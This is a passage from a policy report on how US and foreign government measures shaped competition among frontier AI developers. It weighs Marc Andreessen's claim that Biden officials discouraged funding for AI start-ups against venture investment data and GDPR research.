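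The British Competition and Markets Authority considered the deals one at a time. In 2024 it found that it had no power to review Microsoft's small investment in Mistral or Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. In March 2025, after almost 15 months, it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for review either, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

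The remaining case was Inflection, one of the new labs that had signed the White House commitments. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff, including two of its three founders, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Inflection remained a company but stopped competing at the frontier. The authority decided that hiring a team in this way can count as a merger, but cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had too few users for its loss to matter much.

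The British authority examined five deals and blocked none. Its reasoning about Inflection fits a consumer market better than a technological race, where a lab's prospects depend mainly on its next model. But blocking that deal would not necessarily have made Inflection stronger, as the company had struggled to make money. Venture investors would also have disliked a block, because they often recover their money by selling a company, or at least its staff, to a larger one.

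### Public computing

The main American attempt to provide public computing is the National AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation started a pilot version in January 2024, as Biden's executive order required. It gives researchers and teachers free time on government supercomputers, along with credits that companies donate. Nvidia pledged $30 million in support and Microsoft $20 million. Start-ups can apply only if they hold a federal grant, and most projects are academic.

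Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2024 that the pilot's initial capacity was about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100s. At 40 per cent efficiency, the whole system would take about two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and no one else could use it during that time. The San Francisco lab's planned run would take more than four years. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had over 300 times as much computing power as the pilot's initial capacity.

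More funding would have helped, but perhaps less than its supporters hoped. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic now spends that much on computing and infrastructure in under a month. The Trump administration has kept the project. In 2025 the National Science Foundation offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run it, which is about a quarter of the cost of one training run using 10²⁶ operations.

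The government can buy large computers. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. On the same assumptions, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. But it is for scientific research, and nobody has proposed giving a start-up exclusive use of it for that long.

Other governments have aimed their computing programmes more directly at companies. The European Union lets start-ups use its public supercomputers through centres called AI factories, and it plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Several Chinese cities give AI companies vouchers towards their computing bills. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, but the plan is not due until January 2027 and the state would still have to fund the cluster.

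### Open-weight models

Published model weights are more useful to newcomers than a small share of a supercomputer. A start-up can train an open model further for medicine or programming and avoid most of the cost of training the original.

In his executive order, Biden asked the Commerce Department whether the government should restrict the release of open-weight models. In July 2024 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restrictions for the time being. It assessed marginal risk, meaning how much more harm people could do with an open model than with closed models, search engines and other tools they already had. It did not find enough evidence to justify restrictions, and it noted that open weights spread control of AI among more companies. But it did not rule restrictions out, and it wanted the government to collect evidence, decide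 in advance what would count as a warning sign, and act if one appeared.

Federal policy has followed that advice so far. The Diffusion Rule exempted open weights and some closed models built on them. According to Perkins Coie, such a closed model was controlled only if the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a quarter of the total. At the computing rental price assumed earlier, a start-up could have spent about $35 million on extra training before the control could apply. The Trump administration's 2025 action plan encouraged open models, and its unpublished 2026 review framework excludes them.

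The exemption helps companies that want to work just behind the frontier more than those that want to reach it, because an open model gives everyone, including the leaders, the same starting point. A company that relies on open models can also only build on what others choose to publish.

### A narrower field abroad, much the same field at home

Of these measures, only chip controls have clearly made it harder for identifiable companies to build frontier models, and nearly all of those companies are Chinese. The controls have not stopped them, as DeepSeek and Moonshot showed under the earlier rules. But there are probably somewhat fewer frontier developers worldwide than there would be without the controls, and the number will fall further if officials refuse most licences under the November rule.

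The group of developers building frontier AI in the United States has hardly changed. Regulators left the cloud partnerships alone, and public computing is too small to train a frontier model. Open weights have allowed more developers to work just behind the frontier, though the government contributed to this mainly by not interfering.

The chip controls could eventually work against that last group. Moonshot and Z.AI have published the weights of many of their models, and American start-ups build on them. If Moonshot releases a major model once a year instead of twice, start-ups that rely on its weights will also wait longer for new ones.

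## The claim that officials told investors not to fund AI start-ups

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, went to Washington in May 2024 to talk to the Biden administration about AI. Andreessen later said that officials had told them not to fund AI start-ups. If so, the government discouraged investment more directly than any rule then in force, and did so without publishing anything. Nearly all the evidence comes from the two men's later accounts, which differ on important points.

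### Four accounts in six months

In *Trump Vs. Biden*, a podcast posted on 16 July, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) explained why they were backing Donald Trump for president. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a hostile commentary, quotes the recording at length. Horowitz complained that people in the "inner core" of the White House thought they knew that "startups aren't going to be important" and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models". He thought they were wrong, and said they had apparently never heard of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

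Andreessen was angrier. According to Fortune, he said that Biden's 2023 executive order would create an "OPEC of AI", after the oil producers' cartel, and asked, "Is this ignorance or is this malevolence?" He also said that when the two investors objected that regulating AI models could mean banning kinds of mathematics, someone in the White House replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do it again. Andreessen said he was quoting this reply "verbatim".

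He told a stronger version of the story to the podcaster Joe Rogan in late November, after Trump had won. In Grabien's transcript, *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, he calls that spring's meetings "the most alarming meetings I've ever been in". He says officials described a future with a few large companies under complete government control. He also says they told the investors "don't even start startups", because there was no way start-ups could succeed and "no way that we're going to permit that to happen".

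In a December interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, Andreessen said that officials had told them "flat out" not to do AI start-ups, then rephrased this as "don't fund AI startups". MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, quotes two other parts of the interview. In one, he says that AI start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist". In the other, he says that officials promised to wrap two or three big companies in a "government cocoon", protect them from competition and dictate what they do. He told Weiss that he was paraphrasing when he described the cocoon.

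In January 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Andreessen what he meant by saying that the administration had wanted to kill AI. Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reprints his answer, the most detailed of the four. Andreessen dated the trip to May 2024 and said he had met "very senior people in the White House". They told him that AI would be "a function of two or three large companies" and that "There will be no start-ups". They also said that people could no longer simply start a company and release code on the internet. He did not mention funding in that answer.

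### Forecast, plan or instruction

Officials could have predicted that small AI companies would fall behind, revealed a plan to keep them out, or told the two investors not to fund them. These are different statements, but all three would be bad news for start-ups, and someone retelling the conversation six months later could easily confuse them.

| Account | Words attributed to officials | Reading they support |
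|---|---|---|
| Horowitz, July 2024 | Start-ups "aren't going to be important" | Forecast |
| Andreessen to Rogan, November 2024 | "no way that they can succeed"; "no way that we're going to permit that" | Forecast and plan |
| Andreessen to Weiss, December 2024 | "don't fund AI startups"; "not going to be allowed to exist" | Instruction and plan |
| Andreessen to Douthat, January 2025 | "There will be no start-ups" | Plan |

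In July, Horowitz was clearly disputing a forecast that small companies would fail. He cited distillation, which is a technical reason to think that a small company can catch up cheaply but would be a strange reply to someone who had just announced a ban.

Andreessen's question about ignorance or malevolence is also hard to reconcile with what he said later. If officials had told him in May that they would permit only two or three companies, he already knew in July that they were building a cartel on purpose. The question may have been rhetorical, and he was talking about the executive order at the time, but it would have been natural for him to add that officials had admitted their intent.

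The evidence for an instruction comes only from the interview with Weiss, and even the words quoted there, "Don't fund AI startups", could be advice. An official might say them to an investor who was about to lose money, especially if the official then said there was no point. "Don't even bother", the wording Andreessen used with Rogan, also sounds like advice. An instruction usually comes with some consequence for ignoring it, and Andreessen mentions none for investors in any of these accounts. The White House had no general power to stop a venture fund from buying shares in an American software company, and Andreessen's firm kept investing in AI.

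If the plan was real, it matters less whether officials gave advice or an instruction, because an investor who believes the government is about to close a market does not need to be ordered out of it. The claim that there was a plan is therefore the most important of the three readings, and the evidence for it comes from three interviews with one man.

Andreessen's story may have got stronger because he sharpened it as he retold it, as people do, and some of the qualifications dropped out. That seems likelier than two other explanations. He may have held back in July because Biden was still the Democratic candidate and might have won, but by then he had endorsed Trump and was quoting a White House official word for word, so caution doesn't explain much. Deliberate exaggeration to help Trump doesn't fit well either, because he told the harshest version after the election, when it would have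 been less useful.

### The other investor's memory

Horowitz was at the meetings, and in February 2026 he gave his own account of the exchange about mathematics. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), he recalls telling an official that restricting models amounts to outlawing mathematics. He says the official answered, "Yes, we can do that", and said that the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s. *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues, 2026), the firm's page for the podcast, also refers to a single Biden official.

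Andreessen and Horowitz, who both witnessed the remark, agree that somebody in the White House compared AI to nuclear physics and claimed the power to classify it, which is probably true and alarming in itself. Their accounts differ on how far the official went. In Andreessen's "verbatim" version of July 2024, the official said "we will classify any area of math" that seemed to be leading in a bad direction. In his version for Douthat, officials would do so "if we need to". Horowitz remembers the official saying only that they could do so.

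In one account, a statement about what the government could do had become a statement about what it would do. If the remarks about start-ups changed in the same way, a forecast that small companies would not matter could have become a refusal to permit them, without anybody lying. The comparison can't prove that this happened, and Horowitz gave his version nearly two years after the meetings. He was answering a question about classified science, so his silence on start-ups means little. A direct answer from him on whether anyone in the meetings talked about funding would be better evidence than most of the other testimony.

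### Officials, denials and endorsements

In the July 2024 podcast, Horowitz named three of the officials the investors had met: Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff; Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; and Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary. He added "and so forth", so there were others. He did not say who made which remark, or whether all three meetings took place on the May trip. In 2026 he referred to the official who talked about physics as "he", which would rule out Raimondo.

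A search found no minutes or visitor-log entry, and a log would show only who met whom. An aide's notes, if any survive, could settle what the officials said.

Hetzner (2024) reports in *Marc Andreessen tells Joe Rogan that Silicon Valley is split in half* that the White House did not respond when Fortune asked about the Rogan interview. Several searches found no later public reply from a Biden official, though one may exist. The administration had less than two months left when Hetzner asked, and officials often decline to discuss private meetings, so the lack of a reply does not amount to an admission.

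Sullivan has at least described his general approach. In August 2025 he said in *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, that he had met investors, academics, sceptics and the heads of all the frontier labs while in office. He saw a serious risk that wealth and power would become concentrated if AI's benefits went to very few people. He also said that it was hard to be "too dictating" about rules when nobody knew where the technology was going. These views conflict with wanting two or three protected companies. But Sullivan was speaking as a Harvard professor 15 months after the meetings in question, and another official may have seen things differently.

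Sam Altman of OpenAI came closest to denying the story. When Weiss asked him about Andreessen's claim, he replied, "I don't think it's true", and said he didn't know what Andreessen was referring to. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reports that Altman said he had been in a room with the administration and other AI companies, but had never heard a plan to let only a few companies build AI in return for obedience.

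If the White House had chosen two or three companies to protect, OpenAI would almost certainly have been one of them, so Altman was well placed to hear about the plan but also had a motive to deny it. He had little desire to protect the administration, which he called "not that effective", though he praised Raimondo. His denial is some evidence against a plan that was already under way, but weaker evidence against an idea that officials were still discussing among themselves. He also had no way of knowing what officials had said to two investors when he was not present.

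David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, endorsed the claim on 1 March 2026 by sharing a clip of the Weiss interview on X with the word "True". He added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. According to MRC Free Speech America, the post drew nearly 60 million views. Two days earlier, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, so the old interview was now useful in the dispute with the company.

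Sacks gave no grounds for saying "True", and Andreessen and Horowitz have not said that he attended the meetings. His job might conceivably have given him access to documents about them, but a departing president's papers go to the National Archives, not to the next president's staff. If he had found such a document, publishing it would have greatly strengthened his case against Anthropic. Where Biden's staff worked in 2025 is not evidence of what any of them told an investor in 2024. Sacks was also an old ally of Andreessen and Horowitz. When they endorsed Trump in July 2024, he posted a list of the candidate's supporters in technology and wrote, "Come on in, the water's warm."

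### What Andreessen stood to gain

Andreessen makes his living by funding start-ups, and he was campaigning for them before he told any of these stories. Eleven days before the July podcast, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups. A story about an official saying that start-ups have no future illustrates that argument well.

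His financial interests are mixed. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of corporate influence, counts more than 142 AI companies in his firm's portfolio, including OpenAI and xAI. He also sits on Meta's board. A government cartel would have hurt most of these portfolio companies but might have enriched the firm through its stakes in the largest. He still had good reason to oppose one, since a venture firm needs a steady supply of new companies to invest in.

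He had political interests too. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, the page for the Weiss interview, says he gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump. It also discloses that he and his wife were small early investors in The Free Press, which publishes Weiss's podcast. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides regularly call his firm before anyone else outside government when they consider moves on AI. Andreessen is now a member of the president's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*.

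He had also opposed AI regulation long before the meetings. In June 2023 he published an essay against it, attacking a "government-protected cartel". The cocoon he described to Weiss 18 months later is much like that cartel, except that in this account officials were proposing it. Having expected a cartel for a year, he may have heard one in a careless remark about market structure, though he may also have been quicker than most to recognise a real one.

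Andreessen didn't always report hostility from Washington. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations* (2023) recorded his view that policymakers talked about AI quite differently when China came up. This makes it a little less likely that he would have described any meeting with Democrats as a disaster.

Andreessen's explanations of his break with the Democrats vary. In July 2024 he called a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains the "final straw". According to Hetzner's account of the Rogan interview, he mainly blamed the regulation of cryptocurrency, in which his firm has invested very heavily. He told Douthat that the threat to treat AI like crypto was what convinced the two men to get involved in politics. Bloomberg Law's *Marc Andreessen Bet Big on Trump to Ward Off Tech’s Detractors* (2025) reports that he said his shift crystallised after Biden snubbed him at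 the White House.

People change parties for several reasons at once, so these accounts can all be partly true. It is still odd that he put a tax proposal first among his reasons in July if a senior official had told him in May that AI start-ups were finished. But he believed the tax would end venture capital altogether, and the fate of AI start-ups would hardly have mattered to his firm if that happened.

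Techdirt offers a more cynical explanation, that the investors wanted access to power and resented not getting it. It quotes the investor Jason Calacanis, who said his peers were upset because Biden "didn't return their calls". It also reports finding no public sign that Andreessen and Horowitz regretted their choice after the Trump administration imposed its own restrictions on models in June 2026. Calacanis was describing other people's motives, and resentment would better explain why Andreessen told the story than where it came from.

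### How the claim compares with policy at the time

Nothing the Biden administration published would have limited AI to two or three companies. In its 2023 order, the administration asked the largest developers only for reports and told agencies to protect competition. In July 2024, two months after the investors' trip, the Commerce Department, which Raimondo ran, advised against restricting models with published weights. If she or her staff had wanted to end the release of AI code on the internet, the obvious first step would have been to recommend those restrictions.

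The Federal Trade Commission was meanwhile investigating the deals that tied OpenAI and Anthropic to the big cloud companies. The inquiry suggests that the government did not intend to shelter those firms from competition, but the commission made its own decisions, and White House staff may have had different aims.

The strongest published evidence for Andreessen's claim is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which limited exports of chips and closed models. The officials who wrote it clearly regarded AI as a strategic technology for the government to control. But the rule let American labs of any size train any model they liked, and it exempted open models.

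Officials may have had plans for later that do not appear in published policy. Andreessen told Douthat that they had talked about what they would do in a second term, which they did not get. Such plans would have been difficult to carry out, though. The government could classify nuclear research so thoroughly because it had paid for most of the early work and because Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946. Congress has passed no such law for AI, and private companies do most of the research. Sullivan said in 2025 that AI was the first technology this important to national security which the government "really had very little to do with".

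In June 2026 the Trump administration banned Fable 5 by stretching existing export rules, taking the model off the market in a few hours. A second Biden administration might have tried something similar, so there is reason not to rely too heavily on the lack of a law. But such an order works on a company that already has a product. To prevent people from founding AI companies, the government would have needed something like a licence requirement for training models, which Biden's published policies never proposed for American labs.

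The forecast fits the record much better. In 2024 many well-informed people expected only a few companies to be able to afford frontier models, and the Commerce Department drafted its reporting rule with at most 15 companies in mind. An official who held this view might well have told two investors that AI would come down to two or three large companies, closely regulated by the government, and that start-ups would not be important. This is a guess, but it would account for most of what Andreessen told Douthat, and the officials could have believed they were only describing the market.

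## What the investment record shows

Whatever officials told Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz about AI start-ups in May 2024, it could change who builds AI only if investors acted on it. The same is true of the written rules. Anyone who thinks government policy kept new AI firms out by frightening their backers has to accept four claims:

1. A rule or a warning made new AI firms look like a worse investment.
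2. Investors believed it.
3. They held money back because of it.
4. Fewer firms therefore got funding than would have otherwise.

If any one of these is false, the argument fails. The last is the hardest to check, because nobody can count the firms that would have existed.

### Why a warning could do more harm than a rule

A new lab with a one-in-ten chance of being worth $50 billion, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected value of $5 billion. The Commerce Department's draft reporting rule of 2024 would have cost a developer about $100,000 a year, which is negligible by comparison. But an investor who saw a 20 per cent chance that the government would close the market to newcomers should have valued the lab at only $4 billion. A believable threat of exclusion could therefore reduce a lab's value far more than anything the Biden administration published.

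Some prominent investors were not worried at first. *Two Titans on the Future of AI* (Newcomer, 2023) records two of them discussing Biden's 2023 executive order at an AI conference two weeks after he signed it. Reid Hoffman, who had met Biden the day before, called himself a 95 to 98 per cent supporter of the order. He said "startups are not being impeded right now" and objected mainly to the passage asking the Federal Trade Commission to watch for monopolies. Vinod Khosla called the order "okay" and said his firm was about to close a $3 billion fund.

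Both men had invested early in OpenAI, and Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board. People who already own part of the leading companies have less to fear from rules that keep others out. Hoffman's examples of unimpeded start-ups were OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. He had co-founded Inflection, which lost most of its staff to Microsoft four months after he cited it.

Andreessen says officials warned him against funding AI start-ups, but he did not say so publicly until after Trump had won the election, when those officials had only weeks left in office. Unless other investors heard the same warning, or he and Horowitz passed it on privately, it could have influenced their firm for about six months and hardly anyone else.

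### American funding since 2022

PitchBook, a company that collects data on private investment, publishes a quarterly count with the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the investors' trade body. The figures for AI deals below come from Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026), in *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor*, and the total for the first nine months of 2026 is a calculation from the latest figures published by NVCA (2026). The number of newly funded companies comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and earlier editions of the same index. (The first Stanford is a PitchBook analyst and the second is a university.)

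| Period | US venture money for AI | AI deals | AI's share of all venture money | Newly funded US AI companies | Policy events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $84.1 billion | 5,220 | 36% | 542 | |
| 2023 | $70.6 billion | 4,965 | 42% | 897 | October: Biden's executive order |
| 2024 | $115.8 billion | 5,840 | 54% | About 1,100 | May: the investors' meetings in Washington |
| 2025 | $209.0 billion | 6,827 | 65% | 1,953 | January: Trump revokes the order |
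| 2026, January to June | $355.9 billion | 3,258 | 86% | | June: Fable 5 ban and GPT-5.6 delay |
| 2026, January to September | About $427 billion | | 83% | | |

The only fall in AI investment came in 2023. Biden's executive order can't explain much of the fall, because he signed it with two months of the year left. Venture investment in all industries fell by 30 per cent that year, after a sharp rise in interest rates, while AI investment fell by 16 per cent.

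The order was in force throughout 2024 and ended three weeks into 2025, so comparing the two years is a reasonable test of whether it held investors back. If it did, the number of AI deals should have grown faster in 2025, but it grew by 17 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in 2024. The amount invested did grow faster, by 80 per cent compared with 64 per cent, but a few very large rounds can produce a difference like that.

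Dealmaking probably did not slow in early 2026. PitchBook's count of 3,258 deals in six months is a little below the pace of 2025, but the company learns of many small deals months after they happen and revises its counts upwards.

A larger problem is that companies choose what to call themselves. A firm that sold accounting software in 2022 may sell "AI accounting" in 2025 without having changed very much, and the databases will count it as an AI company. This may be part of the reason why Stanford HAI has the number of newly funded AI companies rising by 78 per cent in 2025, when PitchBook's count of AI deals rose by only 17 per cent. (The two also cover different things, as Stanford HAI's data include private equity and leave out the smallest companies.)

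Relabelling cannot affect the total number of companies, across all industries, that raise venture money for the first time. Stanford's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* counted 5,392 such companies in 2022, 4,674 in 2023 and 4,679 in 2024, and expected about 5,500 for 2025. The lack of growth in 2024 is the closest thing in the national totals to evidence that the order discouraged investment. But the totals cover every kind of start-up, including drug companies, and the count was just as low in 2023, when the order came only at the end of the year.

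The count for the first half of 2026 is 5,674, more than in any of those full years. Stanford and his colleagues attribute the increase to AI, because coding tools have made software cheaper to build and founders can use existing models instead of training their own. A doubling within a year is so abrupt that part of it may also come from a change in how PitchBook estimates unreported deals.

### What the totals hide

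Half of all American venture money in 2025 went to 0.05 per cent of deals, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), which called total deal value misleading. There were about 16,000 deals that year, so half the money went to roughly eight companies. Investment was even more concentrated in the first quarter of 2026, when five companies took $195.6 billion of the $267.2 billion invested (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026).

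Rounds of less than $100 million are a more useful measure, because most start-ups raise their money in them. Stanford and colleagues report these rounds' share of all venture investment, which works out to about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026. Total investment was on course to almost quadruple in two years, while the money going to ordinary start-ups rose by about a tenth, not much more than inflation.

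These amounts cover all industries. In AI alone, however, Stanford HAI counted 4,464 investments of under $50 million worldwide in 2025, up from 2,951 the year before. Investors seem to have backed many more small AI companies, partly at the expense of other start-ups.

The announced size of even the largest rounds can overstate how much new money a company receives at the time. Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second quarter of 2026 included $15 billion that investors had promised earlier. Other companies receive their money in instalments.

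A record year for AI investment is weak evidence that policy didn't discourage anybody. If OpenAI and Anthropic raise $150 billion between them and officials scare investors away from 20 small labs that wanted $100 million each, the total falls by only $2 billion. None of this is evidence that policy did discourage anybody.

### The new labs that investors funded

Counting new AI labs makes more sense, because they were the firms that federal policy might have threatened. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* reports that Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI each raised $2 billion in 2025. The table lists other large rounds since the Washington meetings.

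| Lab | Founded | Founders | Amount raised | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk | $6 billion | May 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and two others | $1 billion | September 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence | | | $2 billion | April 2025 |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief, and colleagues | $2 billion | July 2025 |
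| Mistral (France) | 2023 | Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers | €1.7 billion | September 2025 |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | Two former Google DeepMind researchers | $2 billion | October 2025 |

Dates sometimes differ between databases. PitchBook's *Q3 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* (2025) puts the Thinking Machines round in the second quarter, although the company announced it in July.

The largest recent round for a young AI company went to Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded. KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026) cites a report of 11 June 2026 that Prometheus had raised $12 billion. The company focuses on engineering and manufacturing, so it may not count as a new lab in the sense used here. Another borderline case is Physical Intelligence, which trains general-purpose models for robots and raised $600 million in November 2025.

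The funding of Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors had given up on newcomers. Neither company existed when officials spoke to Andreessen and Horowitz, and neither had a product to sell when it raised its first billion. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its seed round, the first substantial funding a company receives. A typical American seed round is about $3 million.

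Funding on this scale is not enough to make a company a frontier developer. Anthropic spends $2 billion on computing and infrastructure in about 18 days. Of the labs in the table, only xAI, as part of SpaceX, is among Epoch AI's top five developers.

The founders are also unusual because nearly all of them were already famous in the field or very rich. Investors would have competed to fund Sutskever under almost any policy. If officials did frighten investors, the founders who lost funding were probably researchers with a good idea and no reputation, and they don't appear in a list of billion-dollar rounds.

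Little-known teams might struggle to raise money anyway, for commercial reasons. The most successful venture firms have been making fewer and larger early investments, according to a PitchBook indicator that tracks those deals, and a firm that puts hundreds of millions into one celebrated team has less left for teams it has never heard of. In 2025 these firms' early deals took 21 per cent of all the money invested in young companies, up from an average of 13.5 per cent over the previous five years.

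### What Andreessen Horowitz did with its own money

Andreessen and Horowitz heard the alleged warning at first hand, so their own firm should have reacted more strongly than any other.

Andreessen Horowitz took part in xAI's $6 billion round, announced in the month of the Washington trip, but the investors had probably agreed to the deal before the meetings. Safe Superintelligence is a better test because Sutskever and his partners founded it in June 2024, after the meetings. Andreessen Horowitz helped provide the startup's first $1 billion that September, while Biden was still president and election polls were close.

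In 2025, with Trump in office, the firm led the Thinking Machines round. It joined Mistral's round alongside Lightspeed, General Catalyst and Nvidia, according to S&P Global (2025). It also kept funding companies that build on other firms' models. Stanford HAI lists a $68 million round the firm led for Gamma, which makes presentation software.

So the two investors did not stop funding new labs after the meetings. This does not prove that they disbelieved what they had heard. Andreessen had endorsed Trump in July and may have thought Trump would win and remove the threat. He may also have expected a lab with founders as well known as Sutskever to be one of the few the government would allow. And a venture firm has to invest its clients' money somewhere. Perhaps Andreessen Horowitz would have backed more labs in 2024 if officials had been friendlier, but nobody at the firm is known to have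 named a deal it turned down because of the meetings. One such example would be stronger evidence of an effect than all the national totals.

If officials had wanted to cut off funding, they would have needed to reach only a few people. PitchBook-NVCA reported that five venture firms raised 73 per cent of the new money American venture funds collected in the first quarter of 2026. A private warning to the heads of those firms could do real harm without anyone else hearing of it. But sovereign wealth funds, chip makers and cloud companies also finance AI labs, and some of them would gladly have taken a deal that a frightened venture firm had turned down.

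### What a boom can conceal

Investment can grow quickly even while government policy is reducing it. Suppose that policy stopped one in ten of the AI companies that investors would otherwise have funded in 2025. Without that policy, the United States would have had about 2,170 newly funded AI companies instead of 1,953, and growth over 2024 would have been 98 per cent instead of 78 per cent. Readers could not tell from the 78 per cent growth rate alone that more than 200 companies were missing.

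Investors fund so few new labs each year that statistics can't help much in measuring the effect of regulation. If the threat of regulation cut the number funded in a year from eight to six, that would be a loss of a quarter and a serious matter for competition. But the number could easily vary that much from one year to the next by chance.

Companies can also disappear for other reasons. NVCA reports that only 81 new venture firms closed a first fund in the first nine months of 2026, which would make it the worst year in a decade, and that only 18 companies went public in the third quarter. Until investors can sell their old holdings, they have less money for new ones. Unknown founders often get their funding from small, new funds, so a decline in those funds could easily be mistaken for the effect of a government warning.

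Isolating the effect of policy requires a comparison group of companies that shared the boom but were not subject to the rule. The rest of the venture market is the obvious choice, but it is badly flawed because the excitement that followed ChatGPT raised demand for AI companies and not for the others. Between 2023 and 2025, AI investment nearly tripled, while all other venture investment rose by 15 per cent. That counts against policy having deterred a large amount of AI investment, but the excitement could have hidden quite a strong effect.

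It would be better to compare new labs with companies that build products on other firms' models. Both benefited from excitement about AI, but the 2023 order applied only to developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters. A researcher would take companies founded before October 2023, divide them into two groups by how likely they were to cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and check that funding for the two groups moved together before the order. If funding for the group more likely to cross the threshold fell behind after the order, then caught up after the order was revoked in January 2025, that would be good evidence that the order discouraged investment.

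The published totals do not sort companies this way. The closest category in Stanford HAI's data combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. It attracted $143.2 billion worldwide in 2025 and grew faster than any other category, which is the opposite of what we would expect if investors were avoiding labs. But the category includes companies that build data centres as well as companies that train models, and one $40 billion OpenAI round could account for more than a quarter of the total.

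The number of newly funded companies is even less useful, because it would barely change if new frontier labs stopped appearing. Of the 3,499 AI companies worldwide that first received funding in 2025, only 311 worked on generative AI, and few of those would have been training large general-purpose models of their own.

### Venture investment after Europe's data protection law

Economists have made this kind of comparison for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in April 2016 and began enforcing in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using people's personal data, and lets regulators fine them up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) examined what happened to investment in European technology firms.

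The study used two databases of venture deals, covering January 2014 to April 2019, to compare the EU with the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. It assumes that deals in both places would have changed at the same rate without the law. If American deals rose by 10 per cent, for example, European deals should have risen from 100 a month to 110, and the estimated effect of the law is the difference between 110 and the actual number.

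INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, reports that the EU had 26.1 per cent fewer deals a month than expected from the comparison with the United States. In the example, that would mean about 81 deals instead of 110. The drop was about 31 per cent for companies that relied heavily on data and about 30 per cent for companies up to three years old. The effect was strongest in the first six months, and some of it lasted into the next six.

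Jia and colleagues suggest several reasons. Handling data became more expensive, and young companies often had to rely on larger platforms to work out how to comply. Investors also couldn't tell what regulators in each country would accept. This last reason applies most directly to AI because it comes from uncertainty about the rules rather than from obeying them.

Later work by an overlapping group of researchers looked at who had stopped investing. An article for Competition Policy International reported that EU companies lost 22 per cent of their deals with investors from outside the EU, 16 per cent of those with investors from other EU countries, and 12 per cent of those with investors from their own country. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also found that established American investors became less likely to lead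 European rounds or to invest alone. Distant investors probably find it harder to judge a new law and can more easily invest elsewhere.

If American investors brought their money home after the GDPR, the headline figure, which compares Europe with the United States, overstates what Europe lost. Suppose two regions each have 100 deals a month, and a new law in one causes ten deals to move to the other. The first region now has 90 deals and the second 110, so the first appears to be 18 per cent behind although it lost only 10 per cent. Jia and colleagues got similar results when they compared the EU with the rest of the world, where less of the American money would have gone, so the problem may not be severe.

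The period after the law took effect was also short, at less than a year. Databases add many deals late, and if they add European deals later than American ones, the last months will look worse for Europe than they were. A large cut in American corporate taxes at the start of 2018 might also have raised investment in the United States. But a tax cut would not explain the strongest part of the study, its finding that European companies that depended on data did worse than other European companies.

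The GDPR covers almost every company that handles Europeans' personal data, whatever its size. Biden's order and the state laws reached few developers and required little of a new lab, so the 26 per cent figure should not be applied to them. A licence with no exemption for small firms would be closer to the GDPR, and the study gives good reason to worry about such a licence.

The timing of the effect also matters for Andreessen's claim. Jia and colleagues found much smaller effects in the two years between the GDPR's adoption and its enforcement, when investors already knew what the law would require, than after enforcement began. Consumer businesses were an exception and lost deals even before enforcement. If most investors hardly reacted to a law the EU had already passed, they seem unlikely to have abandoned AI start-ups because of a remark in a private meeting about a law that did not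 exist.

### SB 1047, the AI Act and the controls of June 2026

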